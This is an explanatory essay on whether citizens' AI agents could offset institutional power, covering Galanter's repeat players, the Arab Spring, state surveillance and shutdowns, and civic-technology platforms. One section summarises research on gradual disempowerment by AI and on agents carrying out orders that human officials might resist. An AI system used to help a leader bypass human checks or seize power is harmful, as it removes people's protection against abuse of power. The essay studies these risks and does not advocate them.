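# AI agents for citizens, watchdogs and legislatures as a check on institutional power

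## Why citizens might need AI agents against institutions

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to pursue a goal through many steps with tools such as a browser, files or code. Institutions, meaning state bodies and large companies that hold power over the people who deal with them, are adopting agents. Members of the public, journalists, campaign groups and legislators can use them too. It is an open question whether their agents could offset the power that institutions gain from using AI agents, and it builds on an older argument about computers and democracy.

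A language model by itself only produces text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that feeds it documents and web pages, runs the commands it writes, and stores notes so it can carry work from one step to the next. For example, a tenant whose former landlord, a large property company, has kept her deposit could give an agent her lease, photographs and emails and ask it to get the money back. The agent looks up the deposit rules where she lives, checks the company's deductions against the photographs, drafts a demand letter, sends it once she approves, and prepares a small-claims form in case the company doesn't pay by the deadline. The tenant is the agent's principal, the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Because she is a member of the public, it is a citizens' agent. The property company may well run its own agent, perhaps on the same underlying model.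 The two agents differ in who directs them and in how much that principal can do with the result.

### Why institutions usually win

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter proposed studying the legal system by starting with the parties rather than the rules. One-shotters, as he called them, go to court once or rarely. They include injured drivers, divorcing spouses and people accused of crimes. Repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, fight many similar cases and expect to fight more. They have little at stake in any single case and enough resources to plan for the long run. Galanter treated the two types as ends of a continuum, and going to court often does not by itself bring the advantages of a repeat player. A destitute alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is often in court but gains little from it, because he lacks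 the resources to plan.

In the deposit dispute, the company has several advantages over the tenant. It wrote the lease, required the deposit, and has learned from earlier disputes which records to keep. Its staff handle such claims every week, so one more costs little. Its representative may also know the court clerk. Galanter cites research on creditors who regularly used the courts to seize debtors' wages. The clerk arranged the calendar around the heaviest users and tended to believe a creditor he knew over an unfamiliar debtor. The company also has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its refusals believable. And it can risk losing some disputes because it handles hundreds of deposits, whereas a tenant who needs the money for her next rent will take a poor offer to avoid getting nothing.

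Repeat players can also shape the rules by settling cases that might set a precedent against them and pursuing those likely to set one that helps them. The tenant wants her money and has no particular reason to care about the next tenant, so over time precedent comes to favour the repeat players. Galanter's figures show how selective the US government was about its appeals. Its lawyers took to the Supreme Court about a tenth of the defeats they could have appealed there, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

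Many grievances never reach a court. If a claim is small enough, enforcing it costs more than the claimant could win. Galanter compared the system to an iceberg, with judgments at the tip and people who do nothing at the bottom, and suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, add that American courts and similar bodies mostly wait for someone to bring a claim, and that overload then favours whoever can withstand delay. They quote a 1995 opinion in an employment discrimination case, in which Judge Richard Posner observed that the likely award to an hourly worker is rarely large enough to repay the cost of gathering evidence, while the employer has an incentive to spend heavily to deter other suits.

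Galanter called his account speculative, and researchers still dispute it. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on the work he inspired, states that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. Part of the difficulty is that court records cover only disputes that reach a court, so a tenant who gives up after her second unanswered email is not counted in anyone's win rate. Studies of judgments are therefore poorly suited to testing the claim that matters most for citizens' agents, that people give up on good cases.

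Galanter considered four kinds of reform: changing the rules, improving the courts, providing more and better legal services, and strengthening the strategic position of the weaker parties. An agent is most like a legal service, since it supplies expertise and makes a claim cheaper to start, but the tenant is still a one-shotter. Organisations can do more. When the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, fought covenants that barred Black families from buying homes, it chose its clients to advance a long-term legal aim. This made it the repeat player, with strategic advantages over the neighbourhood associations on the other side. Grossman and colleagues also point out that one-shotters can gain such advantages from organisations, or from lawyers who regularly handle similar cases. An agent service that had worked through thousands of deposit disputes might give its users some of the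 benefit of that experience, though they would still need someone to decide which cases to fight and which to settle.

### Countervailing power

In a chapter of his 1952 book *American Capitalism*, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a powerful seller can be restrained by its customers, suppliers and workers. He called this organised response countervailing power. Economists had expected the restraint to come from rival sellers. In the early 1920s, American steel mills ran a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed over. Steelworkers could not easily move away or go without wages. They had reason to form a union because the companies had so much power over them, and the companies made profits that a union could bargain for. Large retail chains put similar pressure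 on manufacturers. They could start producing the goods themselves or buy only from one supplier, but often they only had to keep a manufacturer unsure about the next order.

Galbraith thought that power tends to produce an opposing power by itself. He later admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme", and the original chapter already lists exceptions. The weaker side needs some capacity to organise. Small house builders, for example, bought materials a little at a time and kept paying high prices to suppliers with market power. Countervailing power also fails during inflation, when buyers are plentiful and a seller can ignore any one of them. Cheap AI agents could plausibly make organising easier, but it is much less clear how they could restore the weaker side's leverage once the stronger side can do without it.

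### How AI could widen the gap

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could let institutions do without people in general. The term means a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover by machines. According to the paper, institutions stay roughly in line with what people want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people for labour, taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance. This dependence has given governments a reason to educate the public and extend political rights.

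Kulveit and colleagues' main comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens and can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. The researchers argue that other governments would become more like rentier states if AI systems did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by cutting back citizens' rights than it does now.

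The strongest reply is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes feedback that speeds the decline but omits feedback that would slow it, such as collective action and open conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters bargained and struck for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Countries also have different institutions, so Jedlička expects them to follow different paths rather than all decline together. The oil comparison is consistent with this, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

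This is a good answer to the picture of a passive public, but a weaker objection to the underlying mechanism. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help states predict unrest and shut it down. If both sides are partly right, people have more leverage now than they will have later, so the timing of any counterweight matters a great deal.

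In 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar raised a narrower worry, that AI agents might obey orders that people would resist. A president's orders have always passed through human officials and soldiers, some of whom may object, stall or refuse, but companies build AI agents to carry out instructions. If agents ran large parts of the administration or the armed forces, a leader could direct these institutions without that human check, and in the extreme case use them to seize power. Developers could in principle give agents grounds for conscientious refusal, but Lazar and Cuéllar note that this is not the default and carries its own risks.

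One objection is that human discretion has never reliably favoured the citizen. Galanter's court clerk used his to benefit the creditors he knew. Lazar and Cuéllar partly agree, saying that with the right legal and technical safeguards, a more effective bureaucracy could carry out democratic decisions better and help catch officials who play favourites or enrich themselves. For a parking fine or an ordinary benefit claim, a consistent machine may well treat people better than the clerk did. But the objection does not cover the rare order that nobody should obey, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. People are protected from such orders by the chance that someone will refuse, and a machine's good record on parking fines does not replace that protection.

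### What a citizens' agent might do

Lazar and Cuéllar also sketch three roles for agents on the citizen's side. As a cognitive prosthetic, an agent would help a person work out what she wants and act on it, for instance by choosing news that serves her considered interests instead of a platform's. As a shield, it would hide her digital traces from companies and governments, defend her against cyberattacks, and warn her if an AI companion seemed to be manipulating her. As an advocate, it would assert her rights against a stronger opponent, such as someone who uses lawsuits to wear down critics. A community group could also use an advocate to argue its case in decisions it lacks the staff to follow. The tenant's agent is mostly an advocate. Lazar and Cuéllar borrow Oscar Wilde's complaint that socialism takes too many evenings and apply it to collective action, which agents could make less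 time-consuming.

They are hopeful partly because many companies can train capable models and the cost of running them is falling, so citizens may not have to rely on one supplier's goodwill. Even so, they think that on the present course most people will end up with platform agents, which answer to the company whose service they run on. They also want humans to keep making collective decisions.

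People had similar hopes for personal computers when they were new. *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (Winner, 1984) describes enthusiasts who expected computers to erode the differences between rich and poor. The MIT computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider imagined politics as one giant teleconference. Winner called the enthusiasts "computer romantics" and traced their case to four assumptions: that people are short of information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information therefore makes power more equal.

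Winner rejected all four. He argued that a new library does little for people who cannot read well. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, but in politics a person may understand the situation perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it. Sceptics like him expected the gains to go mainly to large companies, public bureaucracies and intelligence agencies, and he cited studies in which powerful groups adapted computers to keep control. He accepted that a society could get a more democratic result if it worked for one, but he complained that the romantics expected it as a by-product of selling computers.

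AI agents address some of these objections. An agent can read a badly written rule, explain it and file the form, so a person needs less skill to act on information. Winner's doubt about the link between knowledge and power is harder to address, because it concerns what the institution does after it receives the form.

### From information to sanction

A grievance has to travel some distance before it changes anything, and a tool may help on one stretch of the road and not on another. Five steps cover most cases:

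1. Information: a person finds out what happened and which rule applies.
2. Claim: she puts a specific demand to the body responsible.
3. Aggregation: her claim joins similar ones, so that a pattern or an organised group becomes visible.
4. Response: the institution changes what it does.
5. Sanction: the institution bears a cost if it does not respond, such as a court order, a lost election or a budget cut.

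The numbered sequence is not strict. Often the prospect of a sanction is enough to produce the response, as when manufacturers gave in to Galbraith's retailers because they feared losing an order.

In an invented case, a resident hits a pothole. Reporting it used to mean finding out whether the city or the county owned the road, then spending twenty minutes on a form. Now she sends her agent a photograph. Within a minute, the agent identifies the city as the owner, finds its promise to repair such holes in thirty days, and files a complaint that cites the promise. Sixty neighbours' agents do the same, and a residents' group uses another agent to merge the complaints into one map. The city's own agent sends everyone a thank-you message within seconds.

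But the city has one repair crew, a fixed budget and a work schedule that the roads department set in the spring. No court will enforce the thirty-day promise, the local councillor has a safe seat, and the department gets the same money next year whatever it does. The information, claim and aggregation steps took an afternoon instead of several weeks, but two months later the hole is still there.

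Now suppose that the city must pay for any damage caused by a hole it has known about for more than thirty days. The agents and the complaints are the same as before, but each dated report now starts a thirty-day period after which the city may have to pay, so the roads department has a reason to send the crew.

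## What the Arab Spring showed about digital tools and state power

The Arab Spring was a wave of uprisings against authoritarian governments that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread across the Middle East and North Africa. Protesters used social media heavily, and by mid-February 2011 the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had both been forced from office. The uprisings were a much harder test for digital tools than pothole complaints, because these governments could arrest the people who complained and cut off the network they used.

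### Liberation technology and its critics

A few months before the uprisings, the political scientist Larry Diamond explained in *Liberation Technology* (2010) why activists had grounds for hope. He used the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom, mainly computers, the internet, mobile phones and the services that run on them. A government can take over a television station, which sends one message to a passive audience, more easily than it can control millions of phones whose owners can report news, argue about it and call each other out to a protest.

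His opening example comes from China. In 2003, police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not show them a temporary living permit, and he died in custody three days later. Officials recorded a heart attack, but an autopsy authorised by his parents showed that he had been brutally beaten, and a liberal newspaper confirmed their story. The story spread across the country through websites and chat rooms. Other people posted their own experiences of detention, and an online petition asked the national legislature to review the rules. That June, the government announced that it would close all of its more than eight hundred such detention centres. Chinese citizens had changed a national policy, but they could not protect the people who had helped them. Local officials jailed the newspaper's editor and three of his colleagues. The authorities also closed a website run by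 the journalists' lawyer, and in 2009 they arrested him.

Diamond wrote that political organisation, strategy and deeper social and economic forces would decide who won such contests, rather than technology. He recalled that the Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace. In Malaysia, two journalists had started the online newspaper Malaysiakini with about $9,000, and it reported scandals that the establishment papers would not cover. In 2008 the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament. Diamond gave the paper some of the credit but found its effect hard to separate from the effects of a better-educated public and a stronger opposition.

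Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who had helped to organise Egypt's protests, put the hope more boldly when he told CNN on the day President Hosni Mubarak resigned, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet." The transcript in KUNC's *Social Media Advances 'Revolution' In Egypt* (2012) shows that he hedged even then, starting to say that the revolution had begun on Facebook and correcting himself to "a lot of this revolution". He was more careful still in his later book, which WLRN (2012) reviewed, where he wrote, "History is made on the streets, not on the Internet."

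The writer Evgeny Morozov published the best-known objection, *The Net Delusion*, in January 2011. He criticised cyber-utopianism, the naive belief that the internet favours the oppressed, and internet-centrism, the habit of approaching every question about democratic change through the internet instead of starting with the country concerned. Sreberny, in *Cyber-Sceptics Unite*, agreed with him that authoritarian governments are active online too, through surveillance, propaganda and censorship. In *Texting Like It's 1989*, a chapter on Cold War comparisons, Morozov mocked American politicians who likened censorship software to the Berlin Wall and bloggers to Soviet dissidents. He thought anyone who took these metaphors seriously would conclude that dictatorships were doomed once the West had pulled down the digital walls.

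Diamond and Morozov disagreed less than their titles suggest. *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)* (Slee, 2011) quotes a passage showing that Morozov wanted to save the internet's promise for the fight against authoritarianism. Diamond knew that China and Iran had become good at censorship. They differed over where to begin. Diamond wanted rich democracies to pay for tools that get around censorship, while Morozov expected policies that start from the tool to go wrong.

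### Egypt

On 6 June 2010, two police officers in Alexandria beat 28-year-old Khaled Said to death. Four days later, Ghonim created a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", which he ran anonymously. The page carried news of the court case and invited people to peaceful gatherings, and by November it had more than 300,000 followers.

Facebook then took the page down, on the evening of 25 November according to Global Voices' *Egypt* (2010). A parliamentary election was close, and the page's followers were about to be asked to document fraud. Emails in The Daily Beast's *Middle East Uprising* show that Facebook removed the page because its administrator had used a pseudonym and the company required real names. Activists at American human rights groups contacted Richard Allan, Facebook's policy director for Europe, who would not bend the rule but suggested that the page could return if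 a real person's account administered it. Nadine Wahab, an Egyptian émigré in Washington, gave Ghonim her user name and password. The page came back and was used to gather evidence of widespread fraud.

The company applied a general rule that happened to be dangerous for people hiding from the secret police, and no government order appears in this account. The page survived because its supporters knew someone who knew Allan. The administrator of a similar page in Tunisia had no such contacts. According to The Daily Beast, Facebook removed his page five times as it grew. When he appealed, Facebook took three weeks to reply and then asked for a scan of his passport.

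In mid-January 2011, after the Tunisian uprising had succeeded, Ghonim's page called for protests on 25 January through a Facebook event, where people clicked to say they would attend. Those clicks mattered because people deciding whether to protest in a dictatorship need to know how many others will come. Small demonstrations are the most dangerous, since the police can surround them and nobody else may ever hear of them. Suppose one person will go if she expects a thousand others, her brother will go if he expects five thousand, and most of their neighbours want fifty thousand. All of them may want the president gone and still stay at home, because none of them can tell what the others will do. A public list of names gives each of them an estimate, though a rough one, since clicking is much safer than turning up.

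The crowds on 25 January were far larger than expected, and their size persuaded other people and political groups to join a second protest on Friday the 28th. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter on the 26th. At 12:34 a.m. on the 28th, five internet providers shut down their networks, leaving only about 7% of the country with a connection. One provider, Noor, which hosted the stock exchange, stayed online. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026), a series by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, explains how this was possible without a central "kill switch". A handful of companies carried most of the country's traffic, and all of them needed a government licence to operate, so the government could cut off most of the country with a few instructions.

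That Friday, protesters overwhelmed the police and occupied Tahrir Square in central Cairo. This decisive crowd gathered while the internet was almost entirely off, which is evidence against the idea that the uprising needed Facebook at every stage. Nobody knows how many people would have come if the network had stayed on, so it is unclear whether the blackout hurt or helped the protesters. Ghonim believed the government had made a strategic mistake. *Wael Ghonim on 60 Minutes* (Moe, 2011) reports an interview in which he argued that blocking Facebook had shown four million people how frightened the regime was.

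Mubarak resigned on 11 February and handed power to the army, which promised a transition to democracy. In 2012, Egyptians elected a president from the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest opposition organisation. The army removed him in July 2013, after new mass protests, and Egypt has had a military-backed government since. The government has imprisoned human rights defenders and, as EFF notes, passed a cybercrime law in 2018 that can send people to jail for visiting a banned website.

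A plausible reading is that Egypt's protesters in 2011 could make Mubarak a liability to the generals but had no comparable power over the generals themselves. They brought down a president, which had seemed the hardest sanction to achieve, but the military that had kept him in power remained in place.

### What the people in Tahrir Square reported

*Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012) provides the best direct evidence on how people used these tools. About two weeks after Mubarak resigned, their team interviewed 1,200 people who had taken part in the Tahrir protests and kept 1,050 usable questionnaires. The interviewers first stopped people in the streets around the square. After about a hundred interviews, they switched to asking participants for referrals because of interruptions and anxious respondents.

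Nearly half of the sample (48%) had first heard about the protests face to face, 28% through Facebook and 13% by telephone. Satellite television was the first source for only 4% and Twitter for about 1%, despite the headlines about a "Twitter revolution". People also used Facebook to archive and broadcast the protests. Almost half of the respondents had made and shared pictures or video of protests, and a quarter had used Facebook to do so.

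Tufekci and Wilson then examined who had protested on 25 January, the first and riskiest day, as just over a third of the sample had. After adjusting for age, sex, education, internet access and other media use, they found that people who used Facebook to communicate about the protests had about 1.4 times the odds of having attended that day as people who did not. The ratio was almost the same for Twitter and slightly above 1.5 for blogs and the telephone. People who watched satellite television had about half the odds of people who did not.

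These figures suggest that social media helped fill the square early, when numbers mattered most, but they can't show that it caused the turnout. Everyone in the survey had joined the protests at some point, so it compares early arrivals with late ones and leaves out people who stayed at home. Keen activists may also use more channels than other people. One result supports this possibility, since people who had first heard about the protests on Facebook were no more likely to have come on the first day than people who had first heard in person. Referrals also tend to reach people with many contacts, and Tufekci and Wilson say they could not judge how representative their sample was.

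The survey also shows how much the online activity built on ordinary organising. About a third of the respondents had belonged to a union, party, charity or other politically active group. The April 6th movement, one of the networks behind the protests, had formed to support a labour strike. Many of the bloggers knew and trusted each other from conferences in Cairo and Beirut. Fifteen years after the uprisings, EFF attributes them to decades of repression, corruption, labour organising and activism, and says digital tools helped with information and coordination.

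### Tunisia

Tunisia had some of the world's strictest internet controls when the fruit vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire on 17 December 2010, after repeated harassment by local officials. The state blocked websites by address and by keyword. Tunisians had nevertheless built a resilient blogging culture and were used to getting around the filters, so news of the protests left the country before the international media were covering them. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali promised a freer press and fewer internet restrictions, then fled in January 2011.

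Up to this point Tunisia resembled Egypt, but the next ten years went differently. Tunisians held competitive elections and adopted a democratic constitution in 2014. When a political crisis threatened the transition in 2013, the national trade union federation and three other civic organisations brokered an agreement between the rival parties, and they later received the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The union federation was decades old and had members across the country, so it could both call strikes and call them off. No group in Egypt managed to broker a similar deal with the army. But Tunisia's army was also much weaker politically than Egypt's, so the union was not the only reason for the different outcome.

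Even in its democratic years, Tunisia did not fully protect online speech. EFF's *The Crime of Speech* (2016) found that prosecutors were using pre-revolution defamation and drug laws against internet users. In July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He then ruled by decree and replaced the constitution. Tunisians had phones and social media in 2011, 2013 and 2021, but the political result was different each time, which is roughly what one would expect from Morozov's complaint about internet-centrism.

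### The organising that a hashtag skips

Zeynep Tufekci, the sociologist who co-wrote the Tahrir study, was hopeful in 2011 but came to think that the ease of online organising was part of the problem. In 2013 she was in the tear gas at Gezi Park in Istanbul, among protesters who had used the internet to fill the park but had no clear way to turn their numbers into political change.

Tufekci (2017) argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that a march signals to people in power what else its organisers can do. Before the internet, a large march could take six months to organise, because someone had to raise money, arrange transport and get rival groups to agree on a date. An official who saw the crowd could infer that whoever had managed all this might also be able to disrupt business or swing an election. When organisers can gather the same crowd within days using a hashtag, the official has much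 less reason to worry about what they could do next.

Organizing online also lets movements skip the tedious preparation that used to teach people how to make decisions together and gave them some resilience when things went wrong. Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and lay ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. The climbers get much higher than they could have alone, but they lack the skills to handle a storm or a faulty oxygen tank. Movements that grow this way tend to suffer from what she calls "tactical freeze", in which they cannot change tactics, negotiate over their demands or push for specific policies. The American civil rights movement, by contrast, moved between 1955 and 1964 from a bus boycott to sit-ins, then to freedom rides and community-wide campaigns.

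The theory fits Gezi and much of what happened in Egypt, but it has some difficulties. Tufekci herself traces part of the freeze to political culture, since many of these protesters distrusted leaders and formal organisations on principle. If that is the main cause, a movement that wanted leaders could use the same tools without freezing. The Muslim Brotherhood is harder to explain, because its members, money and decades of organising experience won it an election, but the army removed it from power a year later. Organisation may be necessary for lasting change under such a regime, but it isn't sufficient. Tufekci also refuses to call the newer movements failures, because a big protest now comes near the start of a movement, where it used to come near the peak. This is fair to the movements, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any movement without results may still be at an early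 stage.

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young people already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 people on the first day. The government lifted the ban, and the prime minister resigned the next day, while crowds burned the parliament building. Thousands of people then gathered on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should lead the country until an election. Their polls favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister within the week, after talks that also involved the president and the army.

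A leaderless crowd moved from street protest to choosing a candidate in a few days, on a platform that anyone could join, which seems to contradict Tufekci. But the main Discord server belonged to Hami Nepal, a youth charity with experience of disaster relief, so the protesters had an organisation to lean on and people who could talk to the army. Karki also suited several sides, which spared the movement a long negotiation. Nobody could check that the voters in the polls were Nepali, let alone that they spoke for those who were not on Discord. The case shows that an online crowd can make one quick decision when the old government has collapsed, but Tufekci's harder test is the slow bargaining that comes later, when the other side has recovered and can wait.

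### How states adapted

In 2011, governments were improvising. Since then many of them have built permanent systems, and their methods now reach well beyond pulling the plug.

Guinea, Nepal and Myanmar had shut down their internet before Egypt did, but the practice became much more common afterwards. *Digital violence in MENA* (2025), from the digital rights group Access Now, reports at least 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. EFF puts that year's total at 304 and reports that 2025 set a new record. But in the Middle East and North Africa, the number fell from 77 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, though the number of countries affected rose from 15 to 17. These totals also don't reflect how long shutdowns last, and the wartime shutdown in Ethiopia's Tigray region lasted more than two years.

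Many governments have also given themselves legal authority to shut down communications. India issued rules for suspending telecom services in 2017 and strengthened the power in a 2023 law. One Indian tracker has counted more than 900 shutdowns there, almost half of them in Jammu and Kashmir. Kazakhstan allows several agencies to cut the internet without a court decision. Iran has built networks that keep limited domestic connections running while it cuts people off from the global internet. This eases a problem Egypt's government faced in 2011, when it left Noor and the stock exchange online. A government that can block foreign news and keep some domestic services working causes less disruption at home with each shutdown, so it has less reason to hesitate.

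A second response was to leave the network on and monitor it. Some states in the region were already intercepting internet traffic before 2011, and the uprisings sped up this trend. In the years that followed, according to EFF, foreign companies set up monitoring centres that let security agencies collect social media posts in bulk and follow activists in real time. To target individuals, governments could buy spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Its operators have used it against journalists and human rights workers, including staff at Human Rights Watch. Democracies buy it too. NSO has had at least 22 contracts with security and police agencies in 12 European Union countries.

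New criminal laws then made ordinary speech risky. Egypt's 2018 law lets the authorities block any site they consider a threat to national security or the "national economy". In Bahrain, the human rights defender Nabeel Rajab received a five-year prison sentence in 2018 for tweets about the killing of civilians in Yemen. The state doesn't need to catch everyone under such laws, because a few long prison sentences may persuade many other people to keep quiet.

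Finally, governments learned to pressure the platforms themselves. Some require companies to store data inside the country, where officials can seize it, or to appoint a local representative, whom officials can threaten. They can then demand faster removals or users' data, and fine a company or slow its service if it refuses. EFF reports that many companies complied with more takedown requests after 2011, as the companies' transparency reports show. The telecom companies that had carried out shutdowns drew up shared, voluntary human rights principles in 2013, but these did little to stop governments from ordering shutdowns or companies from obeying.

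EFF campaigns against most of these measures, and it lists laws used to jail critics alongside age checks, which democracies also adopt to protect children. It has solid evidence that states now have far more control over online life than in 2011. Its claim that states learned to exert this control from the Arab uprisings is based more on timing, and cheaper surveillance technology would probably have led them to seek more control anyway.

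Activists also adapted, though with fewer resources. During the blackouts in Gaza, volunteers abroad sent people eSIMs, digital SIM cards that can connect a phone to another network. Encrypted messaging and satellite links help in some places. The most durable gain may be the growth of digital rights groups in the region. There were only a few in 2011, and EFF reports that dozens have appeared since, with regular conferences and a formal alliance to put pressure on technology companies. These groups developed slowly, through years of personal contact.

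### What carries over to AI agents

Most citizens' agents will deal with institutions like benefits offices and airlines, which can ignore a complaint without using spyware, and will never face a government like Mubarak's. But people may come to rely on their agents most during a serious conflict with the state, and the record since 2011 is discouraging for that case in several ways.

Like Facebook with its real-name rule, a company that supplies an agent can suspend an activist's account for breaking a general policy, with no political motive, and the activist may wait weeks for a reply. An agent that runs on a company's servers also stops working when the user loses internet access. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, would avoid both problems if the user had a powerful enough computer. During an internet shutdown,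 it could still draft a leaflet but couldn't send it to anyone. Agents also create a new risk, because one that has helped plan a protest may hold an organized record of who agreed to do what, which would make it much easier for the police to investigate.

AI agents may change Tufekci's argument about capacity the most. Facebook helped protesters gather a crowd, but they still had to work out what to ask for and check six months later whether the government had kept its promises. An agent can do much of this work. It could summarise the views of ten thousand members, cost their demands, and prepare replies to the offers a ministry is likely to make. After the protest, it could keep reading budgets and official notices when most volunteers had gone back to work. A movement with such help might be less likely to freeze after its first success, and officials who knew about it would have more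 reason to take the crowd seriously.

But agents could also leave people with even less practice in organising than social media did, by doing more of the work for them. The older, slower way of organising produced paperwork, which a machine can take over, but it also built trust between people who had argued through long meetings and learned who kept their word. Tunisia's union federation could make a bargain in 2013 partly because its members would stick to it. If a minister offers a movement half of what it asked for, an agent can estimate within minutes what the offer is worth, but somebody still has to accept or refuse it, and the other members have to go along with the decision.

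## When civic technology made governments respond

Governments often respond to a complaint about a clinic or a water pipe by thanking the sender and doing nothing. Developers, charities and aid donors have built many tools for dealing with such governments, including maps for reporting broken streetlights, text-message polls, online petitions and sites for requesting official documents. These tools are usually called civic technology, a term that covers any digital tool that helps people deal with, influence or scrutinise government.

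Most of these tools are based on the theory that if residents have the missing facts or an easy way to complain, they will speak up, managers will learn what goes wrong, and the service will improve. This is a more modest version of the computer enthusiasts' beliefs that Winner rejected.

If a village clinic keeps running out of medicine, the mothers who use it may never see a leaflet about stock levels, or may already know about the shortage. Even if they believe the leaflet, they may think complaining is pointless or dangerous. If they do complain, they may reach a nurse who has no say over supplies. The district officer who orders the medicine may have no budget or no reason to care.

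### Many users, few repairs

Peixoto and Fox (2016), in *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?*, gathered evidence on how often 23 such platforms in 17 countries of the global South got a response. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) They separated uptake, meaning how many people use a platform, from responsiveness, meaning whether the institution acts as a result. Earlier research had tended to merge the two. Where the data allowed, they rated responsiveness as high if the authorities had acted on at least half of what people sent in, medium for 20% to 50%, and low for anything less.

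Of the 23 platforms, seven had high responsiveness, four had medium, and twelve had low or none. In Kenya, people sent 3,000 reports through a service called Huduma, and the authorities resolved none of them. Nigerians sent 314 messages through MyVoice and got six replies through the system. Uptake was a poor guide to responsiveness, since only three of the eight platforms with the highest uptake were highly responsive.

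UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a service in Uganda called U-Report, which sent out weekly polls by text message on subjects such as child marriage and schooling. It had more than 299,000 registered users. Newspapers and radio shows publicised the results, which also went to members of parliament, the main intended audience. A detailed evaluation found no systematic evidence that the polls had changed policy or how MPs did their jobs. Nearly half of the participants had some university education and a quarter worked for the government, so MPs could doubt that the results represented their voters' views.

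MajiVoice, a complaints system for Kenya's urban water companies, had much more effect. The companies solved a larger share of complaints in half the time, and 60% of surveyed customers were satisfied. Yet fewer than 3% of the complaints arrived online or by text message. Three-quarters of the customers who complained did so in person, and most of the others telephoned. The technology was useful inside the companies, where staff attached each complaint to a work order that managers could track until the repair was done. A regulator monitored the figures and could start legal action against a company that missed its standards, and renewal of the companies' contracts depended on performance.

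Peixoto and Fox describe two ways a complaint can produce a response. Individual feedback usually works upwards, through managers. For example, a manager sees that one depot leaves most of its leaks unrepaired and disciplines the staff. This depends on the manager wanting to know. Collective action works downwards, because people state a demand in public and politicians may suffer politically for ignoring it. Many platforms combine the two by putting individual reports on a public map.

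The most binding collective arrangement was in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, where residents voted online for investment projects. State law required the government to include the winning projects in its budget, although it carried out only some of them. Petitions had weaker backing. On Pressure Pan, a Brazilian campaigning site, 24% of the campaigns that the site's organisers supported succeeded, and campaigns were three times as likely to succeed when its staff helped mobilise people.

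Government agencies ran or had joined all seven highly responsive platforms, while none of the five led by aid donors rated above low. Five of the seven published what people had sent in, but so did thirteen of the other sixteen, which suggests that publicity made less difference than one might expect. Offline work, such as staff pressing the authorities for an answer, was more common among the highly responsive platforms.

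These patterns are tentative because the sample is small and not random. Some of the success rates also come from the platforms themselves. Rio de Janeiro's hotline reported solving 99% of complaints, while about a quarter of its users were not satisfied. Government involvement may also be more a sign of goodwill than a cause of it, since an agency that agrees to join a complaints platform probably meant to deal with some complaints anyway. Peixoto and Fox reach a similar conclusion, that the platforms mostly helped managers who already wanted to respond and, with a few exceptions, had not yet made unwilling ones care.

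### FixMyStreet and WhatDoTheyKnow

The best-known British examples come from mySociety, a charity whose site FixMyStreet lets anyone mark a pothole or a broken streetlight on a map and sends the report to the council responsible. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, by Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, analysed 399,364 observations from the site. People whose first report succeeded were 57% more likely to send a second. If 20 in every 100 people came back after a failed report, about 31 would come back after a successful one.

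This was not an experiment. Keen users may write clearer reports, which a council finds easier to deal with, and they might have returned anyway. But it's plausible that being ignored discourages people from reporting again. If so, a council that doesn't respond will receive fewer complaints over time and may take that as a sign that things are going well. An agent that kept filing reports after being ignored would at least prevent that mistake.

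The success of a map like this depends heavily on who receives the reports. On Chemi Kucha, a similar site in Georgia, 4% of reported problems were fixed in a year. Por Mi Barrio, in Montevideo, Uruguay, reached about 50%. Its developers had a partnership with the city and sent reports straight into the complaint system that municipal staff already used. The two cities may differ in many other ways, but people marked potholes in much the same way on both sites.

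WhatDoTheyKnow, a site run by mySociety, lets users send freedom of information requests to British public bodies and publishes both the requests and the replies. The law normally requires a public body to answer within twenty working days. If the body doesn't, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, and a court can punish a body that defies the Commissioner's orders. The law requires only the release of information, so a council can disclose its road-repair budget without repairing the road.

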